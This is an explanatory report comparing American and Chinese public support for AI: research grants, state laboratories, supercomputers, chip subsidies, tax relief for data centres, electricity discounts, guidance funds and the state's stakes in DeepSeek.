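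In September 2026 the NSF made the programme permanent by setting up an operations centre under the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Bruch (2026) puts the award for the centre at $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. The money pays for coordination, a website and user support, so the programme still depends on other agencies and companies for most of its computing. In 2023 a federal task force had proposed a much larger version, costing $2.6 billion over six years.

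The NSF's budget has also been uncertain. For fiscal year 2026, the White House proposed cutting it from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion while protecting research on AI and quantum technology. Congress instead approved about $8.75 billion. Protecting AI research alone would have been a weak safeguard for its future, because useful ideas often start in other fields. Barto and Sutton, for example, drew on psychologists' studies of how animals learn.

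### State laboratories and public universities in China

China has built several laboratories that combine government money with staff from universities and companies. The Beijing Academy of AI opened in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city government. In 2021 it presented WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. That ratio overstates the difference between the models, because WuDao used only some of its parameters for each piece of text.

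The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020, releases open-weight models under the name Intern and runs a widely used set of tests for Chinese models. The Zhejiang provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba founded Zhejiang Lab in 2017. It concentrates on computing systems, including satellites that process data in orbit.

None of the three now has a model that rivals the best from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to private companies, and credits the state with strengthening them through research, talent and cheaper computing, some of it provided by vouchers. RAND also found waste, such as inefficient allocation of AI chips.

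Grants reach many more people than the laboratories do. The National Natural Science Foundation of China distributes over 30 billion yuan (more than $4 billion) a year across all the sciences and has treated AI as a separate field since 2018. An ordinary grant is worth several hundred thousand yuan over about four years, which can pay for a few students and some equipment but not for training a large model.

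The government has also expanded AI teaching. The education ministry approved the first 35 undergraduate degrees in AI in 2019, and more than 500 universities offered one in 2024. DeepSeek has benefited from the supply of graduates. The Hoover Institution, an American research institute, found that more than half of the researchers on the company's papers up to early 2025 had studied and worked only in China.

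### From Tsinghua University to Zhipu

The developer Zhipu is an example of how these public routes can combine. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, a public university in Beijing, led a group that built AMiner, a search engine for research papers and their authors. In 2019 members founded Zhipu to turn the group's work into products. Tang later led the WuDao project at the Beijing Academy of AI, which gave the researchers experience with much larger models.

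In 2021 researchers from Tsinghua and the academy published GLM, a method of training language models by having them fill in missing stretches of text. A year later Tsinghua and Zhipu used it to train the 130-billion-parameter model GLM-130B. The researchers acknowledged grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, including one that Tang had won as a distinguished young scholar. Zhipu provided the computing power, using 768 Nvidia A100 chips for about two months.

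Zhipu released its first popular chat model in 2023 and sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Its current open-weight models are still named GLM.

Public money mattered most while the work was cheap. It paid for the Tsinghua group, its students and its method, and Zhipu took over when training required hundreds of chips. Zhipu would probably not exist without the group. It is harder to argue that China would have no strong models without its state laboratories, because DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund. But DeepSeek also hired from public universities, as did Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, who had studied in the Tsinghua group before taking a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon.

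### Public machines and company clusters

Public laboratories once had the best computers for AI. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Companies then began to spend far more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The leading company systems' performance grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public systems.

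Lux, the first major machine for the Genesis Mission, has far less computing power than Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility gives Lux's peak speed for AI training as 20 exaflops, or 20 billion billion calculations a second, from just over 4,000 AMD chips. One Nvidia H100 reaches about 0.002 exaflops at the same numerical precision, so Lux equals roughly 10,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at the equivalent of 1,112,000 H100s, about 110 times as many.

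The government shares Lux with AMD, which is paying part of the cost. Their deal covers Lux and a second machine and is worth $1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. Half of the computing time goes to the Genesis Mission. AMD uses the rest for its own development and testing, and shares it with paying customers.

The Energy Department has bigger machines, but they are still smaller than the largest company systems. El Capitan, which mainly serves nuclear weapons research, has about 44,000 chips that each roughly match an H100 for AI training, or 4 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Solstice, a system planned with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory, would have 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. These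 would equal roughly 230,000 H100s, enough to rival the largest company sites in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest company site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Argonne also expects private investors to pay for much of its expansion. In July 2026 it asked companies how they could help build a centre with 100,000 AI chips. According to *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026), the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private money within 18 months. That is more than all federal commitments to Genesis so far.

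China's best public computer, LineShine at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, ranked first in June 2026 on the Top500, which ranks supercomputers by their speed at precise scientific calculations. It came only fourth on a test with the less precise arithmetic that AI training uses. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026) links the lower ranking to LineShine's design, which uses general processors without dedicated AI chips.

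Small machines are still useful for testing new ideas and teaching students. AlexNet, for example, was trained on only two chips. But some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and academics often cannot test for this without a company's help.

### Researchers who leave for industry

Companies also hire people trained with public money. According to Stanford University's AI Index, new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada went to industry and academia in about equal numbers in 2011. By 2022, about 71 percent went to industry and 20 percent to academia. These moves are one of the main ways public research reaches frontier models. They become a problem when universities lose the people who would have taught the next students, or when researchers stop publishing because their new employers keep results secret.

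A country that pays to train researchers may not get the benefit. MacroPolo, an American research group, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers at American institutions, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Some of China's spending on universities has therefore helped American laboratories, and a change in visa rules or salaries could shift that benefit back to China even if neither country changed its research budget.

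## Public support for chips, data centres and electricity

Research grants cover little of the cost for a developer that needs tens of thousands of chips. Governments can also make chips, data centres and electricity cheaper. The United States does this mostly through tax relief, which any company that meets the conditions can claim, so the public cost rises with private investment. China relies more on state funds, state-owned companies and local governments, which choose projects and often favour Chinese hardware.

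### Grants and tax credits for American chip factories

In 2022 American factories made almost none of the world's most advanced processor chips, and nearly all AI chips came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Congress responded that year with the CHIPS and Science Act, which offered chip makers $39 billion in grants and loans, plus a tax credit for building factories.

A company that wants a grant applies to the Commerce Department and negotiates the amount. The department pays in instalments as the company reaches agreed milestones. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in August 2026 that the department had awarded $31.5 billion to 24 companies for 49 projects and had paid out $13.1 billion of it. Some milestones had fallen behind schedule. Awards have barely grown since January 2025, when they totalled $30.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor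 Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. In its newer awards, the department also considers whether a company will give the government shares, as Intel did in 2025.

The tax credit lets a company that builds a factory for chips or chipmaking equipment subtract a share of the cost from its tax bill, without negotiation. The One Big Beautiful Bill raised that share from 25 to 35 percent for property that enters service from 2026. The credit is also refundable, according to the industry association SEMI, so a company that owes less tax than the credit is worth receives the difference in cash. Unless Congress extends the credit, it will not cover property if its construction starts after 31 December 2026, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*.

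The think tank ITIF (2025) argues that the credit matters more than the better-known grants and loans. TSMC's plans for Arizona support this. TSMC won $6.6 billion in grants when it planned to invest $65 billion in the state, while a 25 percent credit on the same plan could be worth up to $16 billion. In March 2025 it raised its plan to $165 billion without a new grant. The credit may have contributed to this increase, but so may Trump's threat of tariffs on foreign chips and strong demand from American customers. TSMC had announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, two years before the act, although it was already hoping for federal help.

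New factories affect frontier AI slowly. TSMC's first Arizona plant began volume production in late 2024, more than four years after TSMC announced it, and produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in 2025. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5 and 20 percent more than chips from Taiwan. Developers mainly gain a second source of supply in case a war or blockade cuts off Taiwan's. ITIF cites a forecast that the United States will have 28 percent of the world's capacity for advanced processors by 2032. That would greatly change where chips are made but have little effect on the pace of AI unless supply from Taiwan failed.

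### Deducting the cost of servers in one year

Companies in the United States normally deduct the cost of equipment such as servers from their taxable profits over several years. The July 2025 tax law permanently restored a rule that lets them deduct the full cost in the first year. The rule applies to equipment acquired after 19 January 2025, including servers, AI chips, networking gear and cooling systems, and has no upper limit, according to the Compute Law Blog's *Bonus depreciation for AI data center equipment*. The shell of the building generally does not qualify.

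Suppose a company buys $10 billion of servers. At the federal tax rate of 21 percent, the deduction will eventually save it $2.1 billion under either rule. The table shows when it would save the money under the ordinary five-year schedule, which treats the servers as entering service halfway through the first year and so covers six tax years. The last column shows what each saving is worth in the first year if the company discounts future money at 8 percent a year.

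| Tax year | Share of cost deducted | Tax saved ($m) | Value in first year ($m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 420 | 420 |
| 2 | 32% | 672 | 622 |
| 3 | 19.2% | 403 | 346 |
| 4 | 11.52% | 242 | 192 |
| 5 | 11.52% | 242 | 178 |
| 6 | 5.76% | 121 | 82 |
| Total | 100% | 2,100 | 1,840 |

With the full deduction, the company saves all $2.1 billion in the first year. Its first tax bill is $1.68 billion lower than under the ordinary schedule, but its later bills are higher by the same amount in total. The company gains by paying the tax later, and this delay is worth $2.1 billion minus $1.84 billion, or $260 million, which is 2.6 percent of the price of the servers.

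The delay is worth more to a company that needs cash more urgently. It is worth about $140 million at a discount rate of 4 percent and about $360 million at 12 percent. Under the previous rules, companies could have deducted 20 percent of the cost immediately in 2026, so the 2025 law adds about $210 million at a discount rate of 8 percent.

The buyer of the servers gets this tax benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so they gain only if the cloud companies pass on some of the saving. A start-up that buys its own machines but makes no taxable profit has no tax to postpone, although it can carry the loss forward.

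A company that buys more equipment every year can keep replacing old deductions with new ones and postpone the tax for a long time. *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes* (Wamhoff and Gardner, 2026) compares this to an interest-free loan from the government and finds that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together saved $15.3 billion in 2025 through accelerated deductions. If the companies repaid that sum on the schedule in the table, the delay would be worth roughly $2.4 billion, less than 1 percent of what the first three spent on long-lived assets that year. The federal minimum tax on large companies does little to limit the benefit, because Congress allowed accelerated deductions there too.

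Larger totals for "tech tax breaks" cover much more than data centres. ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026) attributes $68 billion of the total to Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, but that figure also includes relief for research, employee stock options and foreign sales. In Wamhoff and Gardner's breakdown, accelerated deductions make up less than a third of the four companies' tax breaks.

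Wamhoff and Gardner think the deduction most likely rewards investments companies would have made anyway. A gain of 2.6 percent is small compared with the growth in AI spending. But most of the biggest spenders had negative free cash flow in late 2026, and an extra $1.7 billion now can pay for more chips even if the company must return it later.

The deduction is least likely to have prompted purchases that companies had already made when the law passed. Congress's tax analysts estimated the cost of applying the deduction to them at $16 billion in 2025 across the whole economy, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). Some companies may have bought early because they expected Congress to act, but the deduction could not have prompted the other purchases.

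### State sales-tax exemptions

A data centre's largest tax break in the United States can come from its state government. Thirty-eight states exempt data centres from some sales taxes, according to *Ohio calls time on data-center tax break after cost balloons* (Levy, 2026). To qualify, a company usually has to invest a minimum sum and create a minimum number of jobs. At a sales-tax rate of 6 percent, a company that buys $10 billion of servers saves $600 million, more than twice the value of the federal deduction in the example. The company never has to pay this money back and can claim the exemption again when it replaces the servers.

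Many states created these exemptions when data centres were a small industry. Bloomberg Tax collected early estimates for several states, and Levy gives the figures for Ohio.

| State | Early annual estimate or cost | Later annual cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ohio | $136 million | nearly $1.6 billion (2025) |
| Virginia | about $100 million | $1.6 billion (fiscal 2025) |
| Texas | $130 million | over $1 billion (fiscal 2025) |
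| Illinois | $10 million | $370 million (four years into the programme) |

Ohio gave up about $2.2 billion in tax revenue through data-centre tax relief in 2024 and 2025, equal to about 6 percent of the roughly $37 billion invested in data centres there. Georgia now expects to lose $2.5 billion in fiscal year 2026, including $1.1 billion that would have gone to local governments, according to figures from the watchdog Good Jobs First that AutoInformed reproduced. In Indiana, Amazon received more than 83 percent of the state's data-centre tax relief in 2025.

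Georgia DOAA's *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) reports a University of Georgia estimate that 30 percent of the state's data centres existed because of the tax exemption and 70 percent would have been there without it. The state gave up $474 million in revenue through the exemption in fiscal year 2025. If the 70 percent received a proportional share of that relief, about $332 million went to data centres that did not need it.

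The researchers credited the exemption with 8,505 construction jobs, 1,641 operating jobs and about $1.25 billion of value added, which is output minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it. But this activity generated only $41.5 million of state tax, less than a tenth of what Georgia gave up. Local governments collect more. A typical three-building complex near Atlanta would pay $27.8 million a year in property tax after local discounts, compared with $33.6 million without them.

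Virginia's legislative auditor made a very different estimate in 2019, that 90 percent of the investment by exempt companies would not have come to the state without the exemption. Cardinal News (2026) reported that the auditor later ranked the exemption as the state's second-best economic incentive, with about $6 of labour income for each dollar of tax relief. That ranking depends heavily on how much of the investment is assumed to result from the exemption. The 90 percent figure also dates from a time when companies had a wider choice of sites with enough electricity. Companies that are short of power have less reason to reject a good site over its sales tax, so Georgia's estimate is probably the better guide to the current boom.

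Even the 30 percent describes only Georgia. National additionality is lower if some of those data centres would otherwise have gone to another state.

The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, rejects the word "subsidy" for these exemptions. It argues that states normally exempt business equipment because a sales tax should fall on the final customer, who effectively pays twice if a state taxes both a machine and its product. This is a good argument about sales tax design, but it is weaker in states that do not tax cloud services, where the exemption leaves both the servers and their output untaxed. In either case, the exemption affects AI by lowering the company's costs.

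Several states have now restricted their tax exemptions for data centres. Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, stopped granting the exemption to new applicants in May 2026, although he said the investment had been worthwhile. TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions* reports that Illinois and Arizona paused theirs from July, and that data-centre costs could rise by 7 percent or more. If investment falls in these states and rises in neighbouring ones, that will be good evidence that the exemptions mainly affect where data centres are built.

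Lawmakers elsewhere may struggle to make a similar decision, because 14 states do not disclose what their tax exemptions cost, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Illinois had approved 27 projects by 2024, up from six in 2020, but stopped including the revenue loss in its annual programme report in fiscal year 2023.

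### Federal land and loans for power plants

In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to make suitable land available for data centres. A project can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million. The Energy Department picked four of its own sites that month: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

Private companies are expected to pay for the buildings and equipment on federal sites. They gain a large, secure site, often with power lines nearby, while the government gives up other uses of the land. Free land worth $100 million would save a company only about 0.4 percent of the cost of a $24 billion data centre. The company would benefit more from getting permits and power sooner, if a federal site makes that possible.

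The Energy Department also lends to power companies. In November 2025 it announced a $1 billion loan to help Constellation restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had agreed a year earlier to buy electricity from the 835-megawatt plant for 20 years. Constellation must repay the loan, so the subsidy is much smaller than $1 billion. If the government charged two percentage points less interest than a private lender, the company would save about $20 million a year at first.

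Constellation decided to restart the reactor before it got the loan, which suggests that the loan did little to bring about the restart. A loan for a plant without a customer would do more to increase the supply of electricity, but taxpayers would be more likely to lose money.

### China's chip fund

China's main national fund for chips is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. Its investors include the finance ministry, state-owned companies and, in the third phase, the largest state banks.

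| Phase | Founded | Capital (bn yuan) | Main investments or aims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2014 | 139 | Chip factories |
| Second | 2019 | 204 | Factories, equipment and materials |
| Third | 2024 | 344 | Equipment, materials and other weak points in the supply chain |

The fund's three phases together have 687 billion yuan of capital, or about $103 billion at the 2026 exchange rate. The fund buys shares in chip companies directly or through smaller funds. The companies owe no interest on this money, and the state may profit if the shares rise but loses its investment if a company fails.

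The fund's first two phases supported SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, and the memory-chip maker YMTC. SMIC now makes AI chips for Huawei, so the fund has helped create an alternative for developers that cannot buy the best American chips. China also exempts qualifying makers of advanced chips from corporate income tax for up to ten years. As with the American credit, AI developers benefit only indirectly, when factories produce more or better chips.

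Some public money for Chinese chips has been wasted. The city of Wuhan backed HSMC, a company that planned to spend 128 billion yuan on advanced factories, but the project collapsed before it had sold any chips. In 2022 the authorities opened corruption investigations into several people who had run the Big Fund or its management company.

DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026), in *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, find that such problems come partly from the design of state funds. Officials want quick results, politics influences the choice of investments, and local funds often have to invest within their own area. They also find that direct subsidies and tax breaks have levelled off or fallen since about 2022, as local governments ran short of money. The state now makes more use of investment funds and instructions to companies, which move part of the cost out of the public budget.

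### The national computing network

In 2022 China began steering new data centres towards inland regions with cheap land and electricity, under a programme called East Data, West Compute. The National Integrated Computing Network is meant to connect these sites with public and private data centres elsewhere. A customer can look for spare capacity on a shared platform and send its work to a distant site.

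China's national computing network has eight main hubs, ten data-centre clusters and more than 10,000 business users, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026), a state media report. The report puts China's total AI computing capacity in June 2026 at 2,185 exaflops, up 177 percent from a year earlier. If that figure uses 16-bit arithmetic, as is common in such statistics, it equals about 2.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. ChinaTalk's independent estimate of 2.8 million, which also counts some machines abroad, is reasonably close.

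American export controls give the network a second purpose. A contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* concludes that chip shortages are pushing Beijing to get more work out of the hardware it already has. Sharing works well for tasks that fit on a few machines, such as answering users' questions or analysing medical images. Training a frontier model is harder to share because thousands of chips must constantly exchange data, so developers prefer to use chips of the same type and keep them close together. The network is therefore more likely to spread the use of AI than to speed up development of the best models.

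Chinese officials are drafting a much larger plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, according to Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state funds, and the rest from bank loans and private capital. State-owned companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites, which the planners want to connect by 2028. The plan was at an early stage and its details could change. Including the power grid could raise the total to at least 5 trillion yuan, according to The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров*.

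At the earlier estimate of 160 billion yuan per gigawatt, 2 trillion yuan would pay for about 12.5 gigawatts, compared with the 28 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds that China had at the end of 2025. But the draft requires at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips, to come from Chinese suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* warns that domestic chip production could slow the network's growth. If factories cannot make enough chips, the state sites will either wait for equipment or take chips that Alibaba and other developers would have bought.

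The clearest effect of the 80 percent rule would be to shift AI development towards Chinese hardware. It would guarantee sales for Huawei and other Chinese chip makers and give developers a reason to adapt their software to Chinese chips. In June 2025 RAND found that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei's chips, and that Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's software were still immature. A developer that switches therefore has to spend engineering time dealing with immature software instead of improving its models.

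### Computing vouchers and cheaper electricity

Several Chinese cities give computing vouchers to start-ups, universities and other small users. The user rents approved computing capacity, and the city pays part of the bill. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these vouchers in 2025, and Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year.

Shanghai's 600 million yuan (about $90 million) would rent about 5,000 H100 chips for a year at $2 an hour each. Hundreds of small companies could use that capacity to adapt existing models or test an idea, but it is far too little to train several frontier models. The vouchers probably lead to the most additional computing use when they go to a new company that could not otherwise rent any machines, and the least when an established company uses them to pay a bill it had already budgeted for.

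Electricity support reaches larger companies. Renewable power in Inner Mongolia costs about 0.35 yuan (5 cents) per kilowatt-hour, according to China Daily. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had moved into the region and invested more than 200 billion yuan in total. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so every 0.1 yuan off the price per kilowatt-hour saves it 876 million yuan ($131 million). Inner Mongolia's low price is not entirely due to subsidies, because wind, sunshine and a cool climate explain part of its advantage.

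In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Sites with foreign chips did not qualify. Companies had complained that Chinese chips used too much power.

Whether a 50 percent discount offsets Chinese chips' higher electricity use depends on the foreign chip used for comparison. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese chips needed 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's H20, a weakened model designed for the Chinese market. The discount more than covers that difference. Goldman Sachs's figures imply that Chinese chips need 3.3 to 10 times as much electricity as imported ones for the same work. Even at half price, that electricity would cost 1.7 to 5 times as much.

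### Idle data centres in China

Cheap land, loans and electricity encouraged many local governments and companies in China to build data centres before they had customers. Caiwei Chen reported in *MIT Technology Review* in March 2025 that, according to Chinese media, up to 80 percent of the newly built computing capacity was unused. Reuters reported in July 2025 that typical utilisation was 20 to 30 percent and that the government was reviewing the sector.

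Some of the builders had little experience with AI. They built data centres in remote regions for training models, but many smaller developers stopped training their own after DeepSeek and Alibaba released strong open-weight models. Demand shifted towards answering users' questions, which often requires data centres closer to large cities. Local governments had also bought chips in small or mixed batches that large developers could not easily combine. As a result, machines went unused while good AI chips were in short supply.

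Local officials still had reason to build data centres, because Beijing had made AI a priority and a new site was visible evidence that they were responding. Local authorities issued 584 policies with AI in their titles in 2025, up from two in 2016, according to *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026). Beijing is now cutting wasteful local subsidies and taking more control of investment. The computing network should also help unused sites find customers, and demand has grown so much since 2025 that the old utilisation rates probably understate use in 2026. These changes do not turn scattered, older chips into a system that can train frontier models.

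### Comparing the two countries

Waste is easier to see in China because some subsidised data centres sit unused. In the United States, the public may pay for a busy data centre that a company would have built without help. Both are poor value for taxpayers, but the American data centre at least produces useful computing.

Jernite, Chen and colleagues argue in *China's AI Policies* that American policy works largely through a few dominant companies, while China spreads support across state-owned operators and many private companies. Tax relief fits this pattern because the companies that buy the most servers receive the most relief. Concentrated support suits frontier training, while China's approach gives more companies a chance but can leave each with too little compute.

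Headline totals are misleading when they mix different kinds of spending. The $295 billion Chinese plan is mostly public money over five years, while the $720–740 billion forecast for the four American companies is private money for 2026 alone. Spread evenly, the Chinese plan would cost $59 billion a year, about 40 percent of the $140–165 billion that Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend annually. It would therefore add substantially to their spending if there were enough chips. The nearest American equivalent is the $46 billion request for military computing, which Congress has not approved.

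The Big Fund's $103 billion is also not directly comparable with $31.5 billion of American grants, because an investment, unlike a grant, may return money. Suppose a private investor would demand 12 percent a year and the Big Fund earns 4 percent a year for ten years. An investment of 100 yuan would grow to 148 yuan, which is worth only 48 yuan today to the private investor, so the other 52 yuan is a subsidy. On these assumptions, the Big Fund's capital contains about $54 billion of subsidy.

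The comparison should also include the American tax credit. If companies complete $200 billion of qualifying investment at the 35 percent rate, the credit will cost $70 billion. Together with the grants, American support would total about $100 billion, nearly twice the Big Fund's. Adding Chinese local subsidies and tax exemptions, or assuming a lower return on the Big Fund's shares, could reverse the result. Still, the Big Fund's size alone does not prove that China subsidises chipmaking more heavily.

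American industrial customers pay an average of about 8 to 9 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, compared with 5 cents in Inner Mongolia. For a one-gigawatt site, a difference of 3.5 cents comes to about $300 million a year. But Goldman Sachs's figures imply that Chinese chips need at least 3.3 times as much electricity for the same work. If so, a developer in Inner Mongolia spends 17 cents or more on electricity for computing that would use 8 to 9 cents of electricity in the United States.

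## State investment funds and government shareholdings

Shares give a government a claim on a company's profits, and some also carry a vote on how the company is run, whereas tax relief and cheap electricity only lower its costs. China has invested in technology companies this way for two decades, mostly through government guidance funds, which use public money to draw other investors into favoured industries. The US government began acquiring shares in technology companies in 2025 and does not yet own part of a leading AI developer.

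### How a guidance fund works

A guidance fund is a form of venture capital, the practice of buying shares in young companies that may fail but could become very valuable. Limited partners supply the money, and a general partner decides where to invest it. Wang (2026) explains in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that the managers of China's national funds rarely choose companies themselves. They usually pass the money to regional funds or private venture capital firms, which know the industry better and can bring in more investors.

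The table follows one yuan of central government money through these levels. The amounts are invented, but the structure and conditions are common.

| Level | Money added | Running total | Typical condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National fund | 1 yuan from the central government | 1 yuan | Invest in a favoured industry, such as AI |
| Regional fund | 1 yuan from a province and its state-owned companies | 2 yuan | Support the region's industrial plan |
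| Fund run by a private manager | 1 yuan from a city and 2 yuan from private investors | 5 yuan | Invest a set amount in the city |
| Start-ups | None, and the manager keeps 1 yuan in fees | 4 yuan | Buy back the shares if the company does not list on time |

The manager's fee is 2 percent of the 5 yuan each year for ten years, or 1 yuan in total, which leaves 4 yuan to invest. If the city wants 1.5 times its own 1 yuan invested locally, 1.5 of those 4 yuan must go to companies there. A start-up from elsewhere may open an office in the city just to qualify. In January 2025 the State Council told local governments not to set up funds to lure companies, and encouraged them to lower or drop local investment requirements.

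The buy-back condition protects the officials and managers who must account for public money. Suppose a start-up receives 1 yuan and promises to buy back the shares with 8 percent annual interest if it has not listed on a stock exchange within five years. If it misses that deadline, it will owe 1.47 yuan. A start-up that has spent the money on research usually cannot pay, and some contracts make the founder personally liable. Wang notes that guidance funds nominally invest for 15 to 20 years but in practice often want results much sooner.

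The central government put in 1 yuan, other public bodies put in 2, and private investors put in 2. Officials can say that the first yuan raised the other 4, but the private money adds to total investment in AI only if its owners would not have invested it in AI anyway.

### How much of the money comes from the state

Investors have committed 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) to guidance funds over two decades, according to Wang, but have not necessarily paid all of it. The China Internet Investment Fund, for example, planned to raise 100 billion yuan and has received 30.1 billion, according to the trade publication 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026).

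Nearly a quarter of the capital that guidance funds invested between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms. That label covers many companies that use AI in products such as cameras or factory equipment, so most of the money had little to do with frontier models.

In 2024 the state supplied 82 percent of new contributions to Chinese venture funds, partly because other investors had left. Wang reports that foreign investors took part in deals worth 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital in 2018 but only about 20 percent in 2023, as tension with the United States grew. New financial rules in 2018 cut off much of the domestic private money, and the government's 2021 campaign against large internet companies discouraged further private investment. By 2024 venture fundraising was at its lowest level in almost a decade.

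The state's share seems to have kept rising. In private equity, which includes venture capital, state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021, according to data from the research firm Zerone cited in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026).

Rhodium Group estimates the state's share of investment in AI companies at about a quarter, much lower than Wang and Chen's estimate of its share of the money in investment funds for all industries. Technology groups such as Tencent often buy shares in AI developers directly rather than through venture funds, so the state dominates Chinese venture capital but not the financing of AI.

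### The two new national funds

China's industry and finance ministries set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund in January 2025, days after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports. The fund has 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion) and a planned life of 13 years. Nearly all of the money came from the third phase of the national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, so adding the two funds' capital would count that money twice.

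The AI fund has been slow to invest. 战投观察 used company records and news reports to identify about 16 deals in the fund's first 21 months. The known payments came to about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund. The true total may be higher, because the government has never published a list of the deals. At a press conference in October 2026, an industry ministry official said only that the fund had invested in a number of good projects.

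Beijing intended the fund for young companies throughout the AI supply chain, according to Wang. But some of its best-known investments are in companies that were already large. The fund paid 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14 percent of Kling, the video-generation business of the social media company Kuaishou, valuing Kling at roughly 123 billion yuan. It also owns 0.8 percent of iFlytek, a speech technology company listed since 2008. Its investments in robotics and AI security companies fit the original purpose better.

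Less than a year after the AI fund, China's economic planning agency and the finance ministry launched a national venture capital guidance fund of 100 billion yuan. It invests through three regional funds, which cover the areas around Beijing and Shanghai and the southern cities near Hong Kong. Wang counts more than 25 deals so far, but they are spread across chips, quantum technology, medicine, AI and other industries. Even if AI received a third of the money, that would be about 33 billion yuan over the life of the fund, less than half of Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026.

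State-owned companies also run their own funds. China Mobile, the largest state telephone operator, has a 26 billion yuan fund with 58 investments, about 43 of them in AI, quantum technology and robotics. China Mobile often becomes a customer or research partner of the companies it invests in. This can affect what they work on more than the money does, because a start-up whose main customer is a telephone operator will build what operators need.

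### What the state owns in DeepSeek

DeepSeek had no outside investors until 2026 and ran for three years on the wealth of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws, and Liang decided that matching it would take far more data and computing power than he could afford, according to *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026).

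In May the *Financial Times* reported that the Big Fund was leading talks on DeepSeek's funding round, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek nears $45 billion valuation as China's state chip fund leads round*. But when DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June, Liang supplied about 20 billion and Tencent about 10 billion. The state's AI fund paid about 980 million yuan, or 2 percent of the total, according to 郑's (2026) *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*.

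Company records from July show that the AI fund owned about 0.28 percent of DeepSeek, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). A stock exchange filing by the luggage maker Anhui Korrun can be used to check this figure. Korrun had invested in a fund that paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265 percent of DeepSeek, which values the company at 350.88 billion yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). At that valuation, 980 million yuan buys 0.28 percent. The *Financial Times* was right that Big Fund money was involved, since the Big Fund finances the AI fund, but the state's part of the deal was very small.

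State investors played a much bigger role in DeepSeek's second round, which raised about 105.5 billion yuan and valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion). About 27 percent of the money came from state-owned capital, according to media reports cited in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026). DeepSeek has not confirmed the terms, but public company records support that figure.

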